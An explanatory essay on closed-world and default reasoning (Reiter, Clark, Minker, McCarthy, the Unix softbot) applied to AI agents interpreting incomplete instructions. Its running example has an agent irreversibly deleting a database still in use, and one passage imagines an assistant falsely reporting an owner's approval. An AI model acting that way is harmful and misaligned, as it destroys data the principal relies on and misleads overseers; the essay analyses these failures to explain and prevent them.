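# Closed-world and default assumptions in how AI systems interpret instructions

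## What an assistant does with facts it does not have

An AI assistant works from incomplete information, because people leave things out of their instructions and the inventories, logs and files it consults have gaps. Closed-world and default assumptions are rules for filling those gaps. Under the closed-world assumption, a system treats a statement as false if its records neither contain nor imply it. Under a default rule, it accepts what is usually true until it finds evidence to the contrary. Researchers in databases and artificial intelligence began formalizing both kinds of rule in the late 1970s. In today's agents, a language model chooses commands and the surrounding software runs them, so an agent can act on such an assumption before anyone has reviewed it.

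Suppose an engineer tells an agent, "Delete the test databases nobody uses." The company's inventory lists alpha and beta as test databases and gamma as a production database, which serves customers. An access log covers the last 90 days and shows only gamma in use. But a job that runs twice a year reads beta, and neither the inventory nor the log records the job.

### One log, three readings

An assistant that makes the closed-world assumption searches for signs that anyone uses alpha or beta, finds none, and concludes that nobody uses either. It deletes both, and the twice-yearly job fails the next time it runs.

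Under the open-world assumption, whatever the records neither contain nor imply is unknown. An assistant that reasons this way cannot tell from the records whether alpha or beta is in use, so it deletes nothing. This preserves beta but leaves the engineer's request unfulfilled. Even a ten-year log with no entry for alpha would not imply that nobody uses it, unless the log was guaranteed to be complete.

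Under the local closed-world assumption, an assistant treats a missing fact as false only when it knows the record is complete for that kind of fact. If a log captures every read from the last 90 days, the assistant can conclude that an item missing from the log was not used in that period, but not that it was never used, because the log doesn't cover earlier reads.

| Rule | Used in the last 90 days? | Used at all? | Result |
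|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | No, for alpha and beta | No, for alpha and beta | Deletes both |
| Open-world | Unknown | Unknown | Leaves both undecided |
| Local closed-world | No, for alpha and beta | Unknown | Leaves both undecided, but can report 90 idle days |

The closed-world assistant went wrong when it inferred "not used" from "not used in the last 90 days". A job that runs every six months falls inside a 90-day window only about half the time. Even the narrower conclusion depends on the log being complete. If the log omits reads by automated accounts, one of them could have read beta yesterday.

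Closing, which means treating an unrecorded fact as false, can prevent an action as well as trigger one, so it is not always less careful than leaving the fact open. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a test of how language models treat missing information, describes an agent that is asked to deploy a piece of software. The record shows that the software passed its tests but has no entry about approval. Given these same facts, the right response depends on whether the record of approvals is complete. If it is incomplete, the approval is unknown and the agent should ask. If it is complete, the missing entry means that there is no approval, and the agent should refuse. Closing prevents deployment because deployment requires approval. Deleting an unused database, however, requires that nothing uses it, so closing leads the agent to delete the database when no use is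 recorded.

### Four gaps in the request

The assistant doesn't know whether anyone uses beta, and that missing fact causes the damage in this story. The engineer's instruction also leaves at least three other things unspecified.

The inventory may be missing some databases. The request covers all unused test databases, so an assistant that works through a list can claim to have finished only if the list is complete. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) addresses this problem for a software robot that ran commands on Unix computers. Earlier planning programs handled a goal such as "move all widgets to the warehouse" by writing one small goal per widget, which works only if the program has a complete list of widgets. The robot could instead run a command that lists every file in a directory, so it did not have to assume that there were no others. For some goals,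 it could also skip the list and issue one command that covers everything in the directory. That shortcut is less attractive for deletion, because a command that deletes every database whose name starts with "test" leaves no chance to check each one first.

Assuming that a list of objects is complete differs from assuming that unlisted facts about those objects are false. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, named the two assumptions separately, calling the first "domain closure". McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, developed a formal method for making the same kind of assumption about objects, that the ones we can find with some property are the only ones that have it.

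The assistant also doesn't know the engineer's goal, which may be to cut the storage bill or just to tidy a cluttered list. If the goal is to save money, moving the data to cheaper storage would work nearly as well as deleting it, and would make a mistake about beta easy to undo. If the goal is to tidy the list, the assistant could hide the databases from it and leave the data where it is.

The request also doesn't say whether the assistant should keep the backups, and nothing in its wording suggests that such a limit is missing. A missing limit usually gives the reader no reason to stop, as a vague word like "handle" would. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made incomplete instructions by cutting pieces out of complete ones, and some of the results still read as complete. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a valid request for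 all users. The paper filtered out such cases because an agent that carries out the shortened request has done a different task correctly.

Other researchers categorise missing information differently. Pu and colleagues use goal, constraint, input and context, which they drew from agents' failures on 33 tasks in a simulated software company. Their goals and constraints correspond to the goal and the limits in the database case, and "input" (which file, which data source) overlaps with objects. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) vary the action, the object and the environment, three attributes that a US government standard for access control requires for deciding whether to authorise a request. Neither scheme has an obvious place for the fact about beta. Both groups create gaps by changing the instruction, but the engineer would probably never have mentioned the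 twice-yearly job in the instruction.

The engineer can settle the goal and the limits in a sentence, but may not know what reads beta. A confident "no, nothing uses it" would only replace the assistant's assumption with the engineer's. Somebody has to check facts and objects directly, for example in the schedule of automatic jobs or the hosting company's own list of databases.

### Terms

The principal is the person or organisation the assistant acts for. In the example, that is the engineer and ultimately the company, which may depend on beta without the engineer knowing.

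The scope of a request is the set of objects and actions the principal meant it to cover. Its wording alone does not determine this. If the engineer would be appalled to lose the backups, the backups are out of scope, even though the request doesn't mention them. Ji and colleagues measure scope by specifying, for each task, the objects the agent should change and everything it must leave alone, then comparing the system before and after the run. They cite real incidents in which agents crossed such boundaries on production systems.

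An underspecified instruction is one that, with the available context, fits several courses of action. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) uses the words "with the available context" to separate underspecification from ambiguity. An ambiguous phrase has two meanings wherever it occurs, whereas underspecification depends on what other information the assistant has. If the assistant has a written company policy that counts a test database as "unused" after 90 idle days and keeps backups for a year, the engineer's line has far fewer readings, even though its wording is the same. Beta would still be deleted, but the company's policy would be at fault. Pu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for requests that lack something critical, and they test whether agents fail without the missing information. In some of their cases the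 agents reliably filled the gap correctly, so an omission in the text does not by itself show that the assistant has a problem.

A default rule allows a conclusion unless there is evidence against it. Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, states the general pattern as "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume...". One such rule could be to assume that a test database with no reads for 90 days is abandoned. Reiter counts the closed-world assumption as one of several defaults. It yields only negative conclusions, such as that nobody uses beta, while others yield positive ones, such as that a given bird can fly.

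All these rules involve nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can force the withdrawal of an earlier conclusion. In ordinary deduction, a valid proof stays valid when a premise is added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes reasoners who "reserve the right to retract" their conclusions. If the assistant is shown the job schedule, it should take back "nobody uses beta", and doing so creates no logical problem. But if it has already deleted beta and the backups, withdrawing the conclusion does not restore the data.

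### Other ways to lose beta

An assistant could delete beta without having drawn a wrong conclusion from a missing fact. It might lack skill and misread the dates in the log or mistype a name, or it might disobey an engineer who had written "leave beta alone".

Invention is harder to tell apart from an error of closing. Suppose the assistant reports that beta's owner approved the deletion, when no such approval exists. She and colleagues would trace the claim back through the request, the tool descriptions and the earlier steps, and find nothing that supports it. They distinguish made-up details like this from an unjustified choice among readings of the request, and both from malice. An error of closing does have a source. The log is real and contains no entry for beta, but the assistant applies a rule that infers more than the log supports. One can write that rule down and check it.

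An assistant may also overlook a fact, meaning that it saw the information but did not use it. *ACCORD* (2026), a study of how language agents fail, distinguishes this from never having acquired the information. The assistant overlooked a fact if it had opened the job schedule an hour earlier and forgotten the line about beta, but it filled a gap if it never opened the schedule. The agent had never acquired the information in 8 of the 30 failures examined on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and in 11 of the 30 on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. In one recurring pattern, the agent found the right file but did not read it, and wrote its next step based on what it expected the file to contain.

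Experiments can be designed to rule out some of these explanations. Pu and colleagues start from tasks on which agents make good progress with the full instruction, so if the agents do worse once information is removed, general incompetence is unlikely to be the cause. Belardinelli and colleagues keep the facts and the question fixed and change only the stated rule for missing facts. A rougher check for a single case is to tell the assistant about the twice-yearly job and run the request again. If it now keeps beta, the missing fact probably made the difference. If it still deletes beta, something else caused the deletion. This check can't distinguish closing from invention, because the added fact may well fix both.

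An assistant can also make the opposite mistake of treating a question as open when its records already answer it. For example, if company policy guarantees that the inventory lists every database, the assistant would be wrong to hold up the work to ask about unlisted ones.

### Why assistants cannot stop closing

Despite what happened to beta, an assistant must sometimes treat an absence as a fact, or it could not delete alpha. Even when told "Delete alpha," it has to assume that the engineer has not changed their mind, that no court has ordered the company to preserve the data, that gamma has no undocumented dependency on alpha, and so on. No engineer could write a request that stated all of these assumptions, because the list has no end.

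Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gives the example of an airline schedule. It lists the flights that exist and omits the routes the airline does not fly, because there are far too many of those to list. A traveller who finds no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that there is none. Reiter notes that this convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain". An airline has that knowledge of its own flights, but the engineer's company does not know everyone who uses beta.

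An assistant cannot solve this problem by asking about every gap. According to Pu and colleagues, questions during long tasks interrupt people, delay the work and reduce trust in the assistant. The answers also have gaps of their own, as when a user replies "Yes, delete both" without mentioning backups.

An assistant can vary which kinds of fact it closes and whether it tells anyone. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes several responses to missing information: an agent may ask and wait, go ahead while asking, go ahead and flag what it assumed, go ahead and treat the assumption as established, or silently drop the affected part of the task. For a draft report, a flagged assumption is often good enough, since the reader can correct it. For beta, telling the engineer "I'm treating 90 idle days as unused" helps a good deal before the deletion, but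 very little afterwards unless the backups survive.

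## Treating unrecorded facts as false, everywhere or only where records are complete

Reiter presented the closed-world assumption as an exact rule at a workshop in 1977 and published it the following year. The rule works on a theory, which is a set of recorded facts together with any rules for deriving more. It covers every ground atom, meaning every simple positive statement about named things, such as "the web shop reads gamma". A theory entails an atom if the atom holds in every situation that fits the theory. Where the theory does not entail an atom, Reiter's rule adds the atom's negation. With T for the theory and ¬A for "not A", a system then answers questions by ordinary deduction from

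T ∪ {¬A : A is a ground atom that T does not entail}

Suppose the engineer's company, whose inventory lists alpha, beta and gamma, also records that the web shop reads gamma and adds a rule that a database is in use if some program reads it. Nobody recorded that gamma is in use, but the theory entails it, so Reiter's rule does not add its negation. The theory does not entail that alpha is in use or that beta is in use, so Reiter's rule adds that neither is.

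Ordinary deduction cannot produce a negative conclusion from these records. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* points out that a theory made of definite clauses (plain facts, and rules with a single positive conclusion) never entails the negation of an atom. The company's facts and its one rule would all still hold if every program read every database and every database were a test database, a production database and in use, so no negative statement follows from them. Reiter gives an example with four teachers and three students, in which the records list four of the twelve possible teacher–student pairs. When the query is who does not teach student B, ordinary deduction yields no names, while the closed-world rule yields the two teachers whom no record links to B.

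Reiter proved that a system can apply the rule without writing out all those negations, provided that adding them would cause no contradiction. The system can instead look up positive facts and combine the results with set operations. For "test databases that are not in use", it takes the set of test databases, {alpha, beta}, and removes every database it can prove to be in use, {gamma}. It then puts the remaining databases, alpha and beta, on the deletion list.

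Translating the request into sets requires care, however. Reiter shows with a counterexample that "some program does not read x" is not the opposite of "some program reads x". The web shop reads gamma and the payroll program does not, so both statements are true of gamma. An assistant that confused "databases that no program reads" with "databases that some program does not read" would put the production database on its list.

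The result also depends on which property the record lists. Suchenek and Sunderraman (1990), in *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases*, compare two ways of tracking purchase orders. If the database lists delayed orders, an order with no entry counts as on time. If it lists punctual orders, an order with no entry counts as late. Likewise, if the engineer's company kept a list of abandoned databases instead of a log of reads, treating unrecorded facts as false would protect beta, because beta would not be on the list. Suchenek and Sunderraman advise listing whichever property is rarer, so that the assumed negatives are usually true. They can still be false in unusual cases, such as a job that runs twice a year.

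### Failed searches, aliases and missing objects

It can be hard to show that a theory does not entail something, and no program can always do it for theories that can build ever-longer expressions. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described a test that a program can run, which infers "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. To check whether beta is in use, the program looks for anything that reads it, finds no entry and answers no.

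Clark's test and Reiter's rule can give different results when a search never ends. Suppose the company adds a rule that a database is in use if its mirror copy is in use, and alpha and beta mirror each other. To prove that alpha is in use, the program must prove that beta is, which requires proving that alpha is. No proof exists, so under Reiter's rule neither is in use. Clark's test gives no answer because the search loops forever without failing.

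Clark justified his test by reading the rules as complete definitions, so that "in use if" becomes "in use if and only if". He called the result the completed database. In the mirror case, it allows either both databases or neither to be in use, so it doesn't justify a negative answer. Jaffar (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved that for Horn theories, in which every clause has at most one positive conclusion, the search fails after finitely many steps exactly when the completed database entails the negation.

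Databases usually also rely on domain closure, which here means that alpha, beta and gamma are the only databases. Reiter later listed it alongside the unique name assumption, under which different names refer to different things, so "beta" cannot be a second name for gamma. An assistant needs both assumptions, plus the closed-world rule, to answer "two" when the engineer asks how many test databases the company has. Unique names ensure that there are at least two, the closed-world rule excludes gamma, and domain closure excludes a fourth database that nobody entered. Each assumption can fail separately. If "beta" is an alias for gamma, deleting beta takes the web shop offline, even if the log of reads is complete.

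### When the rule contradicts itself

The rule might make a theory inconsistent by adding thousands of negations to it. Reiter proved that a consistent Horn theory stays consistent after these additions. A Horn theory may contain prohibitions, such as "no database is both test and production", as well as rules with one positive conclusion.

A short proof uses a single situation, M, in which every atom that the theory entails is true and every other atom is false.

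- If all the conditions of a rule hold in M, the theory entails them, so it also entails the rule's conclusion, which therefore holds in M too.
- If M contained a forbidden combination, the theory would entail every part of that combination and contradict its own prohibition. But the theory was consistent.

So M satisfies the theory. M also makes every added negation true, because the rule negates exactly those atoms that are false in M. The theory and the added negations therefore cannot contradict each other, since they are all true in M.

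The engineer's records form a Horn theory, as many ordinary databases do. But the proof shows only that the added conclusions are consistent with the records and one another. "Nobody uses beta" is false even though it is consistent with everything the company has written down.

Reiter's rule can even produce a contradiction when the recorded facts include an "or" between positive statements. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a client all the current reports from a folder that holds reports A, B and C. A note in the folder reads "Report A or report B was superseded". The note does not entail that A was superseded, since it could be only B, or that B was, since it could be only A. The rule therefore adds that A was not superseded and that B was not, which together contradict the note.

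In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem prover could now derive both that C is out of date and that it isn't. A simpler program that checks one report at a time would not detect the contradiction. It would find no entry against A, B or C and send all three, although the note establishes that at least one is out of date.

Minker's generalised closed-world assumption, from 1982, fixes this by treating fewer atoms as false. Suchenek and Sunderraman explain it through minimal models. A minimal model is a situation that fits the theory but would stop fitting it if any of its true atoms became false. The note about the reports has two minimal models, one in which only A is out of date and one in which only B is. Minker's rule treats an atom as false only if it is false in every minimal model, so it leaves both A and B open. C is current in both models, so the rule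 treats it as current, and the assistant can send C and ask about the others.

This version cannot contradict a consistent theory of this kind, because every minimal model satisfies both the theory and all the denials. For a consistent Horn theory, it gives the same answers as Reiter's rule, because M is then the only minimal model.

Exactly one report is out of date in each minimal model, but Minker's rule does not let the assistant conclude "not both", because it can only be used to deny single atoms. This limit is useful here, since whoever wrote the note may have meant that one or both were out of date. But if the user then confirms that A is out of date, A alone makes the note true. The only remaining minimal model is the one in which B is current, so the assistant infers that B is not out of date and sends it, although nobody has checked it.

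Computing the answer can also take a lot of computation. Suchenek and Sunderraman warn that the number of models grows so quickly that checking them one by one is impossible in practice. Twenty unrelated notes of the form "this report or that one" have more than a million (2^20) minimal models. McCarthy's circumscription also relies on minimal models.

### An apple that the robot has never seen

Minker's rule helps with uncertain facts about listed objects, but a request may concern an unlisted object. Jiang, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Open-World Reasoning for Service Robots*, studied a household robot that is told "Bring me the apple from the kitchen." The robot has a map of the kitchen and a general concept of apples, but it has never seen this apple, so its model contains no apple. Under domain closure, no apple exists, so no plan could deliver one. Yet the request is decent evidence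 that an apple exists.

Jiang and colleagues keep an ordinary closed-world planner and change the model it works with. The robot adds a placeholder object, labels it as an apple and as hypothetical, and records that it could be on any surface in the kitchen. The goal refers to the concept "apple" and not to the placeholder, so any real apple will do. The planner can then produce a complete plan to go to the cupboard, scan it, pick up the hypothetical apple, go to the couch, find the person and hand the apple over.

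In the plan, the scan reveals the hypothetical apple, but a camera can detect only real ones. After each scan, the robot finds that the rest of its plan no longer works, and it plans again with whatever it has seen. In the demonstration, it scanned the cupboard, found no apple and made a new plan for the table, where it saw a real apple and delivered it. If the table had been empty, the robot would have tried the bar, the last unscanned surface. If that had failed too, a diagnostic rule would have led it to conclude that the apple could not be in the kitchen and tell the person so.

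The robot does conclude that an object is absent, but only after searching for it. Because people usually know more about their homes than the robot does, the system's diagnosis rejects as few of the person's implied claims as possible. Its conclusion still depends on assumptions about the search. The system assumes it knows every location, so it would give a false report if the apple were in a cabinet missing from its map. It also counts a scanned surface as free of apples if the camera detected none, even if a cereal box was blocking the view. And the robot needs a model of the requested object, so it could not handle a request for a durian if nobody had modelled durians.

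Jiang and colleagues demonstrate their method but report no success rates, so it is hard to tell how often it works in a real home. They also asked other teams in RoboCup@Home, a competition for domestic robots, how their systems would handle a similar command. Only three teams replied, and all said they relied on prepared sequences of actions rather than a general planner.

### How the Unix softbot earned its closed worlds

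The household robot goes back to treating unrecorded facts as false whenever it plans. The planner that Golden and colleagues built for the University of Washington's software robot, or "softbot", initially treats all unrecorded facts as unknown. It starts treating them as false one area at a time, when an action has given it complete information about that area.

The planner keeps two databases. One holds facts, each with the value true or false. The other holds completeness statements, written LCW, for "local closed world". LCW(Φ) means that the database of facts contains every statement of the form Φ that is true in the world. For example, LCW(f is in /tex) means that the planner has an entry for every file in the directory /tex.

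To look up a statement, the planner goes through three steps:

1. If the statement is in the database of facts, return its recorded value.
2. If it is not there, but the second database entails that the planner has complete information on statements of this kind, return "false".
3. Otherwise, return "unknown".

Suppose the softbot starts with both databases empty and runs `ls -a` in the directory /tex, which contains two files, paper.tex and proofs.tex. The command lists every file in the directory, including any whose names begin with a dot, which plain `ls` omits. The planner records the two files as facts and adds LCW(f is in /tex) to the second database.

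| Question | Before `ls -a` | After `ls -a` |
|---|---|---|
| Is paper.tex in /tex? | Unknown | True |
| Is foo in /tex? | Unknown | False |
| Is foo in /papers? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does paper.tex have 42 words? | Unknown | Unknown |

One completeness statement here replaces an endless list of negative facts, since there is no limit to the number of names that are not in /tex. In the experiments, the second database held 155 statements on average and at most 167.

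The softbot can answer "false" about foo because a programmer described `ls -a` as an action that reveals every file in the directory, and the planner derives the completeness statement from that description. If the description were wrong, the softbot would give confident wrong answers. The engineer's log of database reads would lead to the same problem if someone wrongly certified it as complete.

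A completeness statement can also follow from general knowledge about the world. The planner has a rule that each file has exactly one word count, so once `wc` has returned 42 for paper.tex, the planner can answer "false" for every other number.

If a system has complete records of two sets, it also has complete records of their overlap. A softbot that knows all of Smith's files and all the files in /tex can list all of Smith's files in /tex without running another command, because it has already recorded the owner and location of each one. The reverse inference fails because a complete list of Smith's files in /tex may omit Smith's files elsewhere and other people's files in /tex. The company lost beta because its assistant made the same mistake, treating a log that was complete for "reads in the last 90 days" as complete for "reads".

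People are harder to list than files. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, describe how a softbot handles the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU". The softbot may have a record of one Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, but there may be others. It runs `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, a command that looks up users by name, and records everyone it finds and that the list is complete. If there are several Mitchells, it asks the user to choose. If the user had left out the university, a complete search would have to cover the whole internet. The softbot first estimates how much work the search would take and, if it is a lot, asks for Mitchell's workplace, city or field.

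### Requests about "all files"

Completeness matters most for requests that contain the word "all". If a user wants to print all the files in /papers, the softbot's planner sets a separate goal of getting a complete list of those files. It must plan and run `ls -a` before it can plan a print command for each file it found, and it then runs those commands.

A single command can cover a whole directory without a list of its files, but a later step can undo the result. For example, `chmod g+r *` makes the files in a directory readable by a group of users. If the same plan then creates new.tex in that directory, the files may no longer all be readable by the group. The planner therefore makes sure that new.tex is either readable by the group or outside the directory by the time the plan needs all the files there to be readable.

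Golden and colleagues note that when an agent mixes planning with action, an irreversible command such as `rm`, which deletes files, can make an achievable goal impossible. An agent that knows every file in a directory still doesn't know which ones the user can spare, and Etzioni and Weld proposed separate safety rules for that problem.

### How closure gets lost

A complete list can become incomplete. For example, the softbot may know the length of every file in /papers and need those lengths for a later step. Golden and colleagues distinguish two ways its own actions can spoil this knowledge.

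A softbot that knows the length of every file in /papers can lose that complete knowledge in two ways. The first is information loss, as when the softbot compresses a file and no longer knows its length. The second is domain growth. If the softbot moves a new file into /papers, everything it knew about the old files remains true, but it may not know the new file's length. Moving a file out leaves its knowledge complete, since it still knows the lengths of all the files that remain. Deleting every file in a directory gives the softbot complete knowledge of the directory's contents, whatever it knew before.

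The planner checks for these threats before it acts. To deal with one, it can reorder the plan so that the compression happens before it collects the lengths or after it has used them. It can also establish that the changed file is outside the relevant set. For instance, if it needs only the lengths of PostScript files, a new file of another type makes no difference. If a new file does belong to the set, the planner can measure its length.

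All of this covers changes that the softbot makes or is told about. The planner assumes that nobody else alters the files unnoticed. That is false on a shared computer, where another user can save a file to /tex one second after `ls -a` has finished. The softbot's designers knew this, so they gave its beliefs, including those about completeness, expiry times and added a way to recover from errors. An expiry time limits how long the softbot relies on an old list, but it can't reveal a change that happens before the time is up. It would be safer to repeat the check immediately before a deletion, which a user may not be able to undo.

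### What local closure saved

Golden and colleagues developed this approach largely to save work. For example, a softbot looking for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80 might contact the airline and find none. If it has a completeness statement saying that the airline's answer covers all Alaska flights, it can stop there. Otherwise it has to try every travel agent, some of them more than once because they appear in several directories.

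The experiments compared the softbot with and without completeness statements on two sets of file searches and file moves. The softbot carried what it learned from each problem over to the next.

| Problems | Completeness statements | Plans examined | Steps executed | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 solvable | With | 420 | 55 | 109 seconds |
| 22, of which 13 solvable | Without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 seconds |
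| 14, all solvable | With | 373 | 55 | 94 seconds |
| 14, all solvable | Without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 seconds |

The number of steps fell by a factor of about 13 in the first set and 2.5 in the second. The first set included nine impossible requests, which probably account for much of the difference. With completeness statements, the softbot could quickly establish that no suitable file existed, whereas without them it kept searching. It reached the limit of 100 seconds of processor time on eight problems in the first set and one in the second. In a typical file search it ran 16 unnecessary `ls` commands. Maintaining the second database added less than 15% to the computation needed to examine each plan.

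In *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning*, Etzioni (1997) reported a much larger saving, a hundredfold cut in the number of actions the softbot executed. Drawing a closed-world conclusion took about 2 milliseconds on average, and updating the databases after a change took about 1.2 milliseconds. The saving seems to depend on the tasks, given the gap between the two sets of problems in 1994, so the hundredfold figure is not a good guide to what another system would gain.

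The 1997 method is sound but incomplete, which means that its conclusions follow from its premises but it misses some it could have drawn. It made over 99% of the desired inferences. When it misses one, the lookup returns "unknown" instead of "false", and the softbot runs a check it didn't need. That is a less serious error than a wrong "false". But the 99% figure doesn't measure how often the completeness statements are true, and a sound method can still draw false conclusions from a false statement.

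Later researchers removed the incompleteness for the representations they used. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, present a sound, complete and efficient method that, by their account, covers everything the softbot's method could do. Babaian and Schmolze (2006), in *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*, present a method with the same three properties for planners that do not know the full set of objects, even when that set is infinite.

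## Assuming that nothing is abnormal: circumscription and default rules

Carrying out a request depends on many unstated conditions, such as whether the tools work and whether anything stands in the way. In the paper that introduced circumscription, McCarthy (1980) illustrated this with the old missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals will eat the missionaries if they outnumber them on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When someone objects that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver replies that it doesn't rule one out. If they exclude bridges, he proposes a helicopter. If they show him the intended solution, he points out that the boat may leak or have no oars.

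The solver is annoying, but nothing in the puzzle contradicts him. To contradict him, the puzzle's author would have to exclude an endless list of other ways across the river and possible faults in the boat. Nobody can state all the conditions on which an action's success depends, and this is called the qualification problem. An assistant that deletes alpha faces it too, since it has to assume that no court has ordered the company to preserve the data.

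Assuming that unmentioned objects don't exist rules out the bridge, but also the oars. McCarthy instead writes the general knowledge as "a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it", and then assumes that the only obstacles are those the facts require. The puzzle requires none, so the boat works. The drawback is that the system must treat "something wrong with the boat" as a thing that can exist. McCarthy accepts this, partly because people already talk that way, for instance when they wonder whether the missing oars are the boat's only problem.

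Some of McCarthy's colleagues suggested using probabilities instead, since a bridge is merely unlikely. He answered that people picture the normal crossing before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they need some way to form that picture before they can assign any probabilities. This is a good argument about the first step but a weaker one about what follows, because once the engineer wonders whether some rare job reads beta, the likelihood of such a job matters a great deal.

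McCarthy also distinguished puzzles from real situations. By convention, a puzzle omits nothing relevant, but someone who met these six people at a real river would treat "there is no bridge" as a hypothesis. An engineer's request is closer to the real situation. In another section of the paper, *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, McCarthy noted that a program could carry out a plan based on such a conjecture immediately, or first look for facts that would change the plan.

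### How circumscription works

McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, gave the method a more general form. Each rule of thumb gets an exception for abnormal cases, and the system assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. For the engineer's databases, the theory could contain three statements:

1. Alpha and beta are test databases.
2. A test database that is not abnormal is disposable, meaning that the assistant may delete it.
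3. A database that a scheduled job reads is abnormal.

Whoever sets up the circumscription has to assign every property one of three roles. Here "abnormal" is minimised, "test database" is fixed, and "disposable" and "read by a job" may vary, which means that the system can adjust them in order to make fewer things abnormal. With A for the three statements, Ab for "abnormal" and Z for the properties that may vary, the circumscription is

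A(Ab, Z) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀z′ [ (A(ab′, z′) ∧ ∀x (ab′(x) → Ab(x))) → ∀x (Ab(x) → ab′(x)) ]

The part before the bracket keeps the three statements. The bracket compares the actual properties with every alternative, ab′ and z′. If an alternative satisfies the three statements and makes nothing new abnormal, it must make exactly the same things abnormal, so the set of abnormal things cannot shrink without violating one of the statements. The formula is second-order because ∀ab′ ranges over properties, whereas first-order quantifiers range only over objects.

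The same definition can be stated in terms of minimal models. One situation is preferred to another if the two agree on the fixed properties and the abnormal things in the first are a proper subset of those in the second. A situation that satisfies A is a minimal model if no other situation satisfying A is preferred to it. The conclusions that follow by circumscription are those that hold in all minimal models. Minker's rule also uses minimal models, but it compares situations on every atom.

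One derives a conclusion from the formula by substituting a suitable alternative, here one in which nothing is abnormal, no job reads anything and exactly the test databases are disposable. This alternative satisfies all three statements and adds no abnormal things, so the formula implies that nothing is actually abnormal. Statement 2 then implies that alpha and beta are disposable, so the assistant deletes both.

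Now suppose the engineer remembers the twice-yearly job before the assistant acts, and adds a fourth statement, "a scheduled job reads beta". A model in which nothing is abnormal would now violate statement 3. In every minimal model, beta is abnormal and alpha is not, so alpha is still disposable, but the assistant must withdraw its conclusion about beta.

However, it cannot conclude that beta is *not* disposable, because statement 2 does not cover abnormal databases. An assistant that deletes only what it can prove disposable would keep beta, but one that deletes whatever it cannot prove necessary would still delete it. Similarly, one of McCarthy's rules makes ostriches exceptions to "birds fly", but he needed another to conclude that ostriches normally don't fly.

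A single notion of abnormality works for only a few rules, since everything is abnormal in some way. Suppose the company also assumes that a database has a nightly backup unless the database is abnormal. If the job made beta abnormal in general, the assistant could no longer assume that beta has a backup, even though the job is unrelated to backups. McCarthy therefore divides abnormality into aspects, so that beta can be abnormal with respect to deletion but normal with respect to backups.

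### The same rules, four answers

The three original statements support different conclusions about beta depending on each property's role. In every row of this table, "test database" is fixed and nobody has yet mentioned the job.

| Minimised | Also fixed | May vary | Conclusion about beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Nothing | Disposable, read by a job | Disposable, and no job reads it |
| Abnormal | Read by a job | Disposable | Disposable if no job reads it, which remains unknown |
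| Abnormal | Read by a job, disposable | Nothing | Undecided, even if no job reads it |
| Disposable | Read by a job | Abnormal | Not disposable |

In the first row, the assistant concludes that no job reads beta without looking at the job schedule, because such a job would make beta abnormal and the system minimises abnormality. In the second row, the system takes the schedule as given, whatever it contains, and finds that the decision depends on it, so the assistant knows to check the schedule. In the last row, the system avoids having any disposable databases by making every test database abnormal, which leaves nothing to delete.

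None of these is the logically correct choice. Choosing the first row assumes that the engineer would accept an unverified claim about the schedule, and choosing the last assumes that she would rather keep everything. McCarthy had a similar problem with birds. If the system may vary which things are birds as well as which things fly, it follows that the only birds are those of the kinds his rules name. If it may also vary the kinds, it follows that there are no birds at all, because canaries, ostriches and penguins all require something to be abnormal. He proposed storing the choice of roles in a separate "policy" database, which he admitted was somewhat unsatisfactory.

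The same formula can represent either a guess about the world or an agreement between people. McCarthy's example of an agreement is a customer who orders a bird cage. If the builder leaves off the top, the customer need not pay, even if nobody mentioned that the bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin, the customer should have said so. The agreement would work even if most caged birds were penguins, though customers would then have to say more often that their bird can't fly. Similarly, if the company has told everyone to label any test database they still need, the assistant can take a missing label to mean that nobody needs the database. Without such an agreement, "beta is not abnormal" is only a guess.

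### Default rules

Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, expresses rules of thumb without an abnormality property. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the general form as

α : M β / γ

This means "if you believe α, and β is consistent with what you believe, then believe γ". For the databases, α is "x is a test database", and β and γ are both "x is disposable". A default theory consists of a set of facts, W, and a set of default rules, D.

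An extension is a set of beliefs that the theory supports as a whole. It contains all the facts in W and everything that follows from its members by ordinary deduction. It also contains the conclusion of every default whose condition it includes and whose assumption it does not contradict. Every belief in it must come from the facts and the defaults applied to them.

A default theory can have one extension, several or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* notes that the definition of an extension refers to itself, because a default must be consistent with everything the system accepts, including what it accepts because of that default. Suppose an office rule reads "if it is consistent to assume that Room 4 is free, conclude that it is taken", and nothing else bears on Room 4. If the system does not apply the rule, the assumption is consistent, so the rule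 requires it to conclude that Room 4 is taken. If it does apply the rule, that conclusion contradicts the assumption. Neither option satisfies the definition, so the theory has no extension.

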